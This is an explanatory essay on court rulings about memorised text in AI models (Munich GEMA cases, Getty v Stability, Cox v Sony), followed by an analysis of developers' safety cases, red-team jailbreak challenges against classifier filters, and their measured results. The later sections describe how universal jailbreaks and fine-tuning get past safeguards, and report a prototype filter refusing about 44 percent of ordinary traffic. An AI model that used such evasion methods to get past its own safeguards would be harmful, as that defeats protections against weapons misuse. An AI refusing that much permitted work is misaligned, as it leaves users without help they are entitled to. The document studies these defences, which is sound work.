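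The judges concluded that the lyrics were in the model, since it could not have produced such long and complex texts by chance. A rough calculation supports them. A model that had never seen a lyric would get 50 tokens in a row right about once in 10^15 attempts, even if it guessed each next token correctly half the time.

The court then had to decide whether memorized lyrics are a copy. Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with a device. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, and that their parameters only reflect patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The judges thought it made no difference whether the parameters were described as storing texts or reflecting patterns. An MP3 file discards much of the original recording, and some JPEG files scatter the data for a picture throughout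 the file, yet both are copies. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights a lyric was located.

The judges also considered text that is hard to extract from a model. They wrote that this difficulty might mean a work is not available to the public, but that the model would still be a copy, even if retrieving the text required special knowledge or full access to the parameters. Refusals and filters make text harder to extract, so they could help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT made the lyrics available to the public, but not against the claim that the model contains them.

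German law lets developers copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has objected. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling a training set, but held that it does not cover lyrics in the finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in GPT-4 and GPT-4o themselves and in ChatGPT's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A new filter might satisfy the order for the answers but not for the models. OpenAI had told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn a particular text, so the company might have to retrain or withdraw a model. The case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court and was still under appeal on August 19, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

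In July 2026, GEMA won a similar case against Suno, whose software generates songs. According to the law firm CMS, the Munich court held that storing protected songs in the model infringes copyright, and that giving them to users infringes a separate right. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second ruling adds less support than one from a different court would. The chamber also applied US law to Suno's training in the United States. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the chamber concluded that fair use does not protect the training of a music generator whose outputs reproduce the works it learned from, but this conclusion does not bind US courts.

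### What Getty conceded in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a seemingly opposite result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. The law firm Wiggin (2025) explains that Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the case because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. Stability had also blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing images, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on outputs.

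An output restriction introduced during the lawsuit thus helped end the claim about outputs. It did not affect Getty's remaining copyright claim, that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK.

Getty accepted that the weights did not store its photographs, but argued that they were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying the photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be an electronic file, but held that something that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

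The two courts disagreed less than it seems from their results, because they worked from different facts. The Munich judges saw answers from the model that reproduced recognisable lyrics, and found as a fact that the model contained those lyrics. The London judge worked from Getty's concession that the model contained no photographs. A claimant in London who could prove memorization would have a case that Getty did not make.

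Getty has permission to appeal. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* identifies the main question as whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. If the Court of Appeal decides it need not, even a model that has memorized nothing could infringe, and no output restriction would prevent that.

### Copies or statistics?

US law also defines a copy broadly, as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method and from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, with the aid of a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose article the Munich judges cited, argue that a model that has memorized a work fits this definition even if it never regurgitates the work.

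A model can be far smaller than its training data and still contain a copy of a particular novel, though people who say that weights are only statistics often cite this difference in size. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text, so it cannot contain all of that text. But the first *Harry Potter* book is under half a megabyte, so the model could easily contain it.

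OpenAI's better argument in Munich was that a model does nothing without a prompt. It computes probabilities for particular words only when it processes what a user has typed, so the user's input always helps determine the answer, which is not true of an MP3 player. And if a text counts as being in a model whenever some prompt can produce it, every capable model contains every text, because a user can dictate the words.

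OpenAI illustrated the point with a riddle. It gave the chatbot 13 small tasks, each with a one-word answer, and told it to join the answers. One task was to multiply six by six, and another was to name the goalkeeper of Germany's 2014 World Cup team, Manuel Neuer, whose surname also means "new". The answers formed lines from the choruses of two of the disputed songs.

The limit should depend on how much of the text the prompt supplied. The user who wrote the riddle had to know the lyrics already and supplied every word through the clues, whereas GEMA's lawyers supplied a title and got back the verses. If an answer contains far more of a specific text than the prompt did, and the system has not looked the text up, the rest must have come from the model. This test supports the Munich ruling without implying that every model is a copy of every book.

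In the United States, a developer whose model is found to be a copy could still claim fair use and rely on its output restriction under the third and fourth factors. Judge Alsup assumed memorization and still found Anthropic's training fair, and HathiTrust won although nobody doubted that its scans were copies. In Munich, OpenAI had no defence for the copy in the model once the court rejected its argument that the model held only statistics.

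### Weights that anyone can download

If the weights behind a commercial chatbot contain a novel, the developer has made a copy of it but gives users only the chatbot's answers. If the model is open-weight, each download passes on another copy of the novel, which involves the copyright owner's separate right to control distribution.

In the London judgment, Stability won the claim over importing its model into the UK only because the weights contained no copy. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge found that offering the weights for download in the UK, where people then downloaded them, amounted to importing them. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know it.

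The fair-use argument from output restrictions is also weakest when the developer releases the model's weights. The filters on the developer's servers are not included in the release. The effects of refusal training are, but users can undo them with further training, as Liu and colleagues' results for Llama suggest. The developer therefore arguably gives the public access to everything a competent user can extract from the model.

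The developer of an open-weight model can attach a licence with promises like those in Google's contracts with the libraries. But unlike the libraries, the licensees are an unlimited number of strangers who did not supply the books, and the developer cannot take the weights back from someone who breaks the terms. Its best defence is to show that the model has memorized little, as Meta did with the books of the thirteen *Kadrey* plaintiffs.

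A court also has fewer ways to stop infringement when a model is open-weight. The Suno judges could order the company to stop offering its model in Germany. A similar order against the developer of an open-weight model would stop new downloads from that developer, but it would not affect copies already on other people's computers.

### Who is responsible for the output?

When a chatbot reproduces protected text, developers often blame the user. OpenAI told the New York court in 2024 that The New York Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. It meant that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to obtain its own articles. Anthropic argues that when Claude produces lyrics, users have caused it to do so.

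US law gives this argument some support. In 2008, the Second Circuit held that when a cable company let customers record programmes on its servers, the customer who pressed the button made the copy, not the company. The company chose the channels, but the court did not think that was enough to make it the copier.

Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison between a model and a video recorder. An empty recorder can copy any programme equally easily, but a model is much better at producing the texts it has memorized, an ability it gained from the developer's training before anyone used it. Someone who presses "record" selects the programme, whereas a chatbot can regurgitate a novel to a user who never asked for it.

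The judges in Munich held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it controlled how they came about. OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data and was responsible for the models' architecture, according to an English version of the court's press release reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. The judges accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but thought GEMA's questions were too simple to have provoked the outputs.

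OpenAI objected that GEMA's lawyers tried their prompts several times. For some tests, the lawyers also set up custom versions of the chatbot and told them they were experts who knew every lyric. This prompting was more elaborate than a casual question but much less elaborate than the riddle. Suno also blamed GEMA's prompts and, like OpenAI, lost. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that relatively simple prompts were enough to reproduce the songs.

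Ahmed and colleagues' experiments fall on both sides of this line. Gemini and Grok complied with plain requests, so a Munich judge would probably hold their developers responsible for the text. Getting the book from Claude took a jailbreak, which looks much more like provocation. If it counts as provocation, the restriction would have protected Anthropic from liability for the output even though it failed to block the text. But the jailbreak would also be strong evidence that the model contained the book, and Anthropic would still be responsible for that.

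The London judge also had to decide who was responsible for outputs in a trade mark claim. Some images from early versions of Stable Diffusion carried imitations of Getty's watermarks. Stability blamed its users, but the judge said Stability was "the only entity with any control in any meaningful sense" over the watermarks. No user had asked for a watermark, so this reasoning may not apply when a user works hard to extract a particular text.

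The EU's highest court is considering a similar question about Google's chatbot, Gemini. In November 2026, an adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges do not have to follow the adviser.

### Napster, Grokster and Cox

If a US court holds that the user made the infringing copy, the developer may still be liable for helping. Much of the law on this comes from cases about online music sharing, some of which involved filters that didn't catch everything.

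Napster ran a central index through which users found songs on one another's computers. In 2001, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Napster had to block songs the record companies had identified. Napster first blocked songs by file name, and users misspelled the names to get around it. It then tried software that recognised the recordings, which it reported was more than 99 percent effective. The trial judge ordered the service to stay offline until it had brought the filter's errors as close to zero as it could. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2002, and Napster never reopened in its original form.

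Grokster distributed file-sharing software that needed no central index. In 2005, the Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it promotes its product as a tool for infringement. The evidence against Grokster included its pursuit of former Napster users and its failure to develop any filter. The Court added in a footnote that failing to develop a filter would not by itself make a company liable if the product also had substantial lawful uses.

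On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed liability for contributory copyright infringement in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox, an internet provider, had received at least 163,148 infringement notices in about two years and had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

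All nine justices voted to reverse in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*. Justice Thomas wrote for seven, as Crouch (2026) notes in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*. The majority held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Thomas wrote that "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it" is not enough, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict* (2026). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but would have kept broader forms of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

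The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* concludes that copyright owners will find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what users do. A chatbot developer that installs an imperfect filter is in a better position than Cox, the internet provider in that case, which did very little to stop infringement. It would be hard to argue that the developer intended infringement when it had tried to prevent it.

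The protection from *Cox* has two limits. First, the Supreme Court did not review vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits from infringement it has the right and ability to stop, even if it does not know about the infringement. Napster had also lost on that ground. Second, and more importantly, the ruling concerns companies that help someone else to infringe. Cox carried data that its subscribers chose, while a chatbot writes the answer. If a court decides, as the Munich judges did, that the developer itself made the copy, the developer's intentions are no defence.

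### Guardrails as evidence of knowledge

An output filter examines prompts and outputs, so the developer may learn of infringement through it. In October 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss music publishers' claim that Anthropic had contributed to infringement by Claude's users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that the publishers alleged Anthropic's guardrails analysed prompts and outputs and so alerted the company when Claude produced copyrighted lyrics. Lee found it plausible that Anthropic therefore had actual knowledge of specific infringements.

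Judge Lee also let the publishers pursue a vicarious liability claim. They alleged that Anthropic was paid when users asked for lyrics and again when Claude supplied them through the API. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so she did not decide what Anthropic knew or earned.

Her ruling gave developers a reason not to monitor their chatbots carefully, because monitoring would produce evidence against them. *Cox* removed much of that incentive five months later, since knowledge alone no longer makes a company liable for its users' infringement. The publishers later moved to drop their secondary claims, which left their argument that Anthropic itself infringed.

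Even under that argument, guardrail records could affect the damages. US law allows up to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each of the 499 songs in the publishers' request for a ruling counts as a separate work, a finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum from about $15 million to about $75 million. Wilfulness would be easier to prove if the records showed that Anthropic knew Claude was reproducing certain lyrics and did nothing, and harder if they showed that it fixed such failures quickly.

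### Is a jailbreak illegal circumvention?

Developers would have a stronger case for blaming users if getting past a refusal were itself unlawful. Since 1998, US law has prohibited circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The usual example is breaking the encryption on a DVD. The measure does not have to be strong. In 2000, a New York judge ruled that the law protected DVD encryption even though a teenager had helped to break it.

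A December 2025 ruling in the OpenAI litigation suggests that the law might treat bypassing a restriction as circumvention only if the restriction controls access. Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files, which websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Judge Stein dismissed the circumvention claim, comparing such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn.

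The statute describes a measure that gives people access when they apply some information or process "with the authority of the copyright owner", such as a password or a licensed DVD player. A chatbot's refusal does keep the novel from a user who asks for it, which a sign would not, and an output filter that deletes the text before it reaches the screen is even more like a lock. But a refusal gives authorised readers no way to get the text, and the developer installed it without the novelist's authority, often while fighting the novelist in court.

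The statute also distinguishes measures that control access from measures that only prevent copying. Getting around the latter does not break this law, although selling tools for doing so can. A court might see a refusal to recite a novel as a measure that only prevents copying, especially if the user already owns the book.

In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the law against circumvention for researchers who test generative AI systems for bias and similar faults. It declined mainly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from that law. This reasoning is some evidence against treating every jailbreak as circumvention, though it does not bind courts.

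Developers also have a reason not to argue that a jailbreaker gained access to a novel through the chatbot. They would have to concede that the model contains the novel, and OpenAI told the Munich court that its models contain no such texts.

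## How do developers' safety claims rest on output restrictions?

OpenAI told the Munich court that its models store no particular texts, but it concedes much more about computer crime. *Path to Astra*, the company's September 2026 statement, says its model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't base a claim that Astra is safe on a lack of hacking skill. If Astra is safe to release, something must keep criminals from using that skill.

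*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two ways to argue that a release is safe. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not give dangerous help even without safeguards. Output restrictions matter only in a mitigation-based case, where the developer accepts that the model could give such help but argues that safeguards stop people from misusing it.

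A developer making an inability case must first switch off the restrictions, because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI used to rerun such tests on the restricted model to see whether its safeguards worked. It now calls that approach "flawed", probably because the test questions are plain requests for help, whereas attackers disguise theirs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, refused a plain request for the text of *Harry Potter* but not a disguised one.

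### How the inability argument ran out

In April 2025, OpenAI could still make an inability case for every model it had released. It wrote that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy. Its most advanced models could not pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity even without safeguards, but OpenAI expected that they soon could.

Anthropic could no longer make this argument a month later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been far enough below this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind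 from that of any model they had tried.

Anthropic turned on stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, though it had not established that it had. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability can therefore fail before anyone has shown that the model has that ability. As a model gets close to a threshold, tests take longer and give less conclusive results, and a developer that wants to release it anyway has to rely on safeguards.

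Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, contains two safety arguments. If a model reaches none of Google's capability thresholds, the company accepts the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google must show that the risk remaining after its mitigations is acceptable.

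OpenAI has two thresholds for requiring safeguards. A model that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm is rated "High" and needs safeguards before release. A model that creates a new kind of threat is rated "Critical" and needs them during development too. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. A filter between the model and its customers cannot support a safety claim about development, because the model's users at that stage are inside the company.

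### What the companies ask of their safeguards

Each company has its own wording for what safeguards must achieve:

- Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires them to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".
- OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
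- Google requires them to bring the increase in the likelihood of harm from a release down to "an acceptable level". For its higher thresholds, it also requires a safety case.

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Three months later, it promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy behind ASL-3, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. It devotes a chapter to regular risk reports and covers the safety levels in an appendix.

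Anthropic's standard describes an attacker, while OpenAI's and Google's describe the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A safeguard could therefore meet one type of standard and fail the other. A weak filter might leave little risk if hardly anyone wants to misuse the model, and a very strong one might leave too much if a single failure could kill thousands. None of the three standards contains a number, so a critic cannot tell from the wording how many hours of attack a "persistent" attempt involves or how much risk is "acceptable".

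Whether a developer considers a release safe can also depend on competitors' models. Google reasons that if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements in that situation, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it discloses the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because a criminal will probably choose the least protected model, but "safe" then means only that the release adds little to the risk that already exists.

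OpenAI lists three claims that a developer can make about malicious users, and they depend on output restrictions to different degrees. "Robustness" is the claim that users cannot get harmful help at all, for example because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. "Usage monitoring" is the claim that, after the model has helped a user, the developer will notice and stop them before they do harm on an unacceptable scale. "Trust-based access" is the claim that the people the developer admits will not misuse the model, whatever it outputs.

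Anthropic combined three safeguards for Opus 4. Classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate software looks for misuse afterwards. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking, so that a laboratory with a good reason to ask can still get answers.

The experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of the added risk came from help over a long period, with many exchanges. Anthropic therefore worries most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. A jailbreak that works once, or that makes the model much less capable, would be of little use to someone who needs months of advice. Anthropic did not design these safeguards to keep every dangerous fact from users. According to its report, they often block the chemical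 formula of sarin, for example, but are not meant to.

### From hours of testing to a level of risk

A developer still needs a way to decide from test results whether to release a system. Clymer and colleagues work one out for their hypothetical developer, following guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where three of the six authors work. The guidance has five steps, in which a developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them, and argues that all this is enough.

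1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. Members of a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, try to have each request fulfilled. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unrestricted model's. It records how much time each tester needed.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't ban the testers, but tells them when it would have done so. A second team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.
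4. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed in that time with no assistant and with an unrestricted one.
5. The developer uses the measured delay to work out the chance of success with the safeguards in place.

The expected harm per year is then

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the assistant minus R without it.

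Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unrestricted assistant. Getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days, so

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and many novices will have given up by then.

Suppose novices make one request a day, and the red team needed two extra days for each. Every stage of the project then takes three times as long. Someone who gives up after nine months gets only as far as she would have got in three months with an unrestricted assistant. Someone who gives up after one month gets as far as the tenth day, and the model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. With invented figures for the rest, the calculation looks like this:

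| Time before giving up | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Unrestricted assistant | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 9 months | 1 | 0.5% | 6% | 2% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | 0.008 | 0.150 | 0.035 |

If a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, the unrestricted assistant adds 142 expected deaths a year (0.150 − 0.008, times 1,000). The assistant with safeguards adds 27, or about one extra successful attack every 37 years. A developer with a limit of 50 could release the assistant only with its safeguards.

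Only the two-day delay comes from testing the safeguards. Experts supply the other figures, partly from tests of the unrestricted model. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally better than having no model. The relative result is more reliable than the absolute one, because the safeguards remove about four-fifths of the added risk in this example whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. But the decision to release depends on the absolute figure of 27, which is proportional to the number of attempts, and nobody has measured that number.

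Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is the same with or without the assistant, which is the weakest assumption in the model. An assistant that makes a weapon easier to build may well tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. If its release doubled the number of attempts from ten to twenty, the added deaths would rise from 27 to 62, above the limit, even though the safeguards worked exactly as measured. Clymer and colleagues reply that a developer can make every assumption conservative, here by using the highest plausible number of attempts. They also warn that very cautious estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

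The same assumption affects the answer to sudden failures. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the delay disappears for everyone, and in the example the added risk eventually climbs back to 142. The rise is gradual because novices still have months of work to do. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. But the simulation assumes that the published jailbreak does not change how many people try, and news of a widely shared jailbreak might lead more people to try.

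Clymer and colleagues concede that their method works better for slow threats than for fast ones. If a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, the safeguards add little delay and the developer does not have a month to respond. Astra may pose this problem, because a model that can find and exploit a flaw without step-by-step guidance might need only a short instruction.

### Removing the knowledge instead

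OpenAI lists training-data filtering and unlearning alongside refusals under "robustness". Both techniques aim to erase dangerous knowledge from the model. If they succeed, the developer can make an inability case about that knowledge, and the claim holds even if someone jailbreaks the model, because the model no longer has the knowledge to reveal.

Filtering dangerous information out of training data has better evidence behind it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long attempts to restore the missing knowledge of biological threats, but they could still use such knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. An assistant that searches the web can bring that knowledge into its own prompt, so a developer might still need to restrict its searches and answers.

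A developer also has to decide what to filter from the training data before the expensive part of training begins. Anthropic became concerned about Opus 4 because of tests on a trained model, and by then filtering would have meant restarting training. Filtering also withholds knowledge from every user, including those, such as a vaccine laboratory, that Anthropic can exempt from a classifier.

Filtering training data is less promising for preventing computer crime. Someone who can find a flaw in a program to repair it can also find one to exploit it. Removing texts about hacking would not remove this skill from a model that had learned to program well, and removing the programming texts would ruin the product.

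Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. It would avoid the problem of timing, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. Developers can check by training the model a little more and seeing whether the knowledge returns. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that it might, since fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought back text from other authors' books.

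In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, filtering resisted such retraining far better than safeguards added after pre-training. Unlearning also happens after pre-training, so the result is a reason to doubt it, though it doesn't rule out a better unlearning method. OpenAI told the Munich court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn a particular text. In its framework, OpenAI lists unlearning only as an example of what might support a safety claim, and notes that many of the listed techniques need further research.

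### Releases that wait for a filter

For the most capable models, developers still depend on restrictions, and a developer that doubts its restrictions has a reason not to release a model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He wrote that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on developers' safeguards and "how they test them".

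Anthropic would have had no reason to wait for better filters if it had thought its new models incapable of serious harm. The pause is also better evidence of what the company believes than a policy document would be, because it has a commercial cost. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its new shareholders presumably wanted new products.

Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Better output filters would not achieve either aim, because they don't stop a thief from copying the weights or change what a model is inclined to do.

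In August, however, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company had dropped its earlier promise to halt whenever safeguards were not ready for a model's capabilities. The November pause was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic can also choose to end it.

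## How well do safeguards against dangerous outputs hold up when tested?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has got past the safeguards of every AI system it has tested. Its experts needed ten minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for another that came out six months later. Anthropic's tests of its own filters show a similar pattern, in which skilled people who keep trying tend to get through but have to work harder than they used to.

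### A prototype that refused almost half of all requests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained these filters. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what users may and may not get. It allows explaining household chemicals, for example, but not helping someone purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then wrote examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. The researchers translated and reworded these examples and added machine-written attacks, so that the filters would learn to recognise disguised harmful content. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence.

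Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten of Anthropic's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these people spent 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers, even though an answer counted if it was half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant had six answers across all their reports.

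One reported attempt seemed at first to have succeeded. The filter had detected the harmful answer, but a programming error let the user see up to 128 more tokens after that.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Claude, which no company could accept in a product. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The 183 participants had not attacked this version, which the researchers tested on a fixed collection of attacks instead. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that summarises the paper, reports that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86 percent without the classifiers to 4.4 percent with them. The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak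 therefore apply to the prototype, not to the version with the low refusal rate.

The 86 percent also depends on the choice of attacks, because the researchers kept only those that worked on an unrestricted model. In another test, on a sample of the participants' own prompts, a version of Claude with refusal training but no classifiers gave harmful answers only 14 percent of the time. Even an unrestricted model did so only 16 percent of the time, probably because participants had changed the questions so much. The prototype's classifiers cut the 14 percent to 0.5 percent, a twenty-eightfold reduction, compared with about twentyfold in the test that gave the 86 percent.

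### A week in public

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Over one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

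Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it would investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses. Both points are fair, but the filters by themselves lasted less than a week.

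Totals such as 3,700 hours overstate how exhaustive these tests were, because most participants started from scratch. Participants averaged about 11 hours each in the public challenge and 26 in the earlier test of the prototype. When Anthropic later tested a similar pair of classifiers, the people who found universal jailbreaks reported spending 27 hours on average. Many participants in the first two tests may have stopped too early.

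The programmer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because they were worried about novices who need help throughout a long project, as Anthropic later was with Opus 4. In their simple model of such a project, an attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.6^10) of getting all ten.

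That calculation treats the steps as independent, but a universal jailbreak works on all of them, so the protection disappears as soon as someone finds one. The argument also works only for projects that need many answers. If one answer is enough to do serious harm, Willison's objection is right.

### The 2026 successors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer designs against the original pair of classifiers. The original output classifier judged an answer without seeing the question, and some harmful answers look innocent on their own. The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together.

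The exchange classifier was more robust but took 50 percent more compute to run, so the researchers next added a lightweight classifier that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final design, a linear probe does the first check by applying a simple formula to the model's internal activity. The model has to compute this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. Ball and colleagues had argued that safety requires access to a model's internals, and the probe is a modest example of such access.

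Anthropic paid people to try to get each design to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack is a high-risk failure if it got at least six answers with half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and universal if it got all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk failures | Universal | Real traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
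| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because there were so few failures. At the original pair's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, but would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The final design may well be the strongest, but its single failure is not enough to establish that it is better than the two-stage design before it.

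Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent. Most of that drop came before the new designs, since the original pair in their table had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent.

The result for the two-stage design depended on who was testing. Paid participants found no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

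A successful attack can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the original classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's answers to difficult science questions with four choices each. The model normally got 74.2 percent right, but it got 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under the other, which is not much better than guessing. A novice who got past the filter with the second attack would have received a lot of bad advice. But the difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find methods that impair the model less.

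### What UK evaluators found

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks that extract forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

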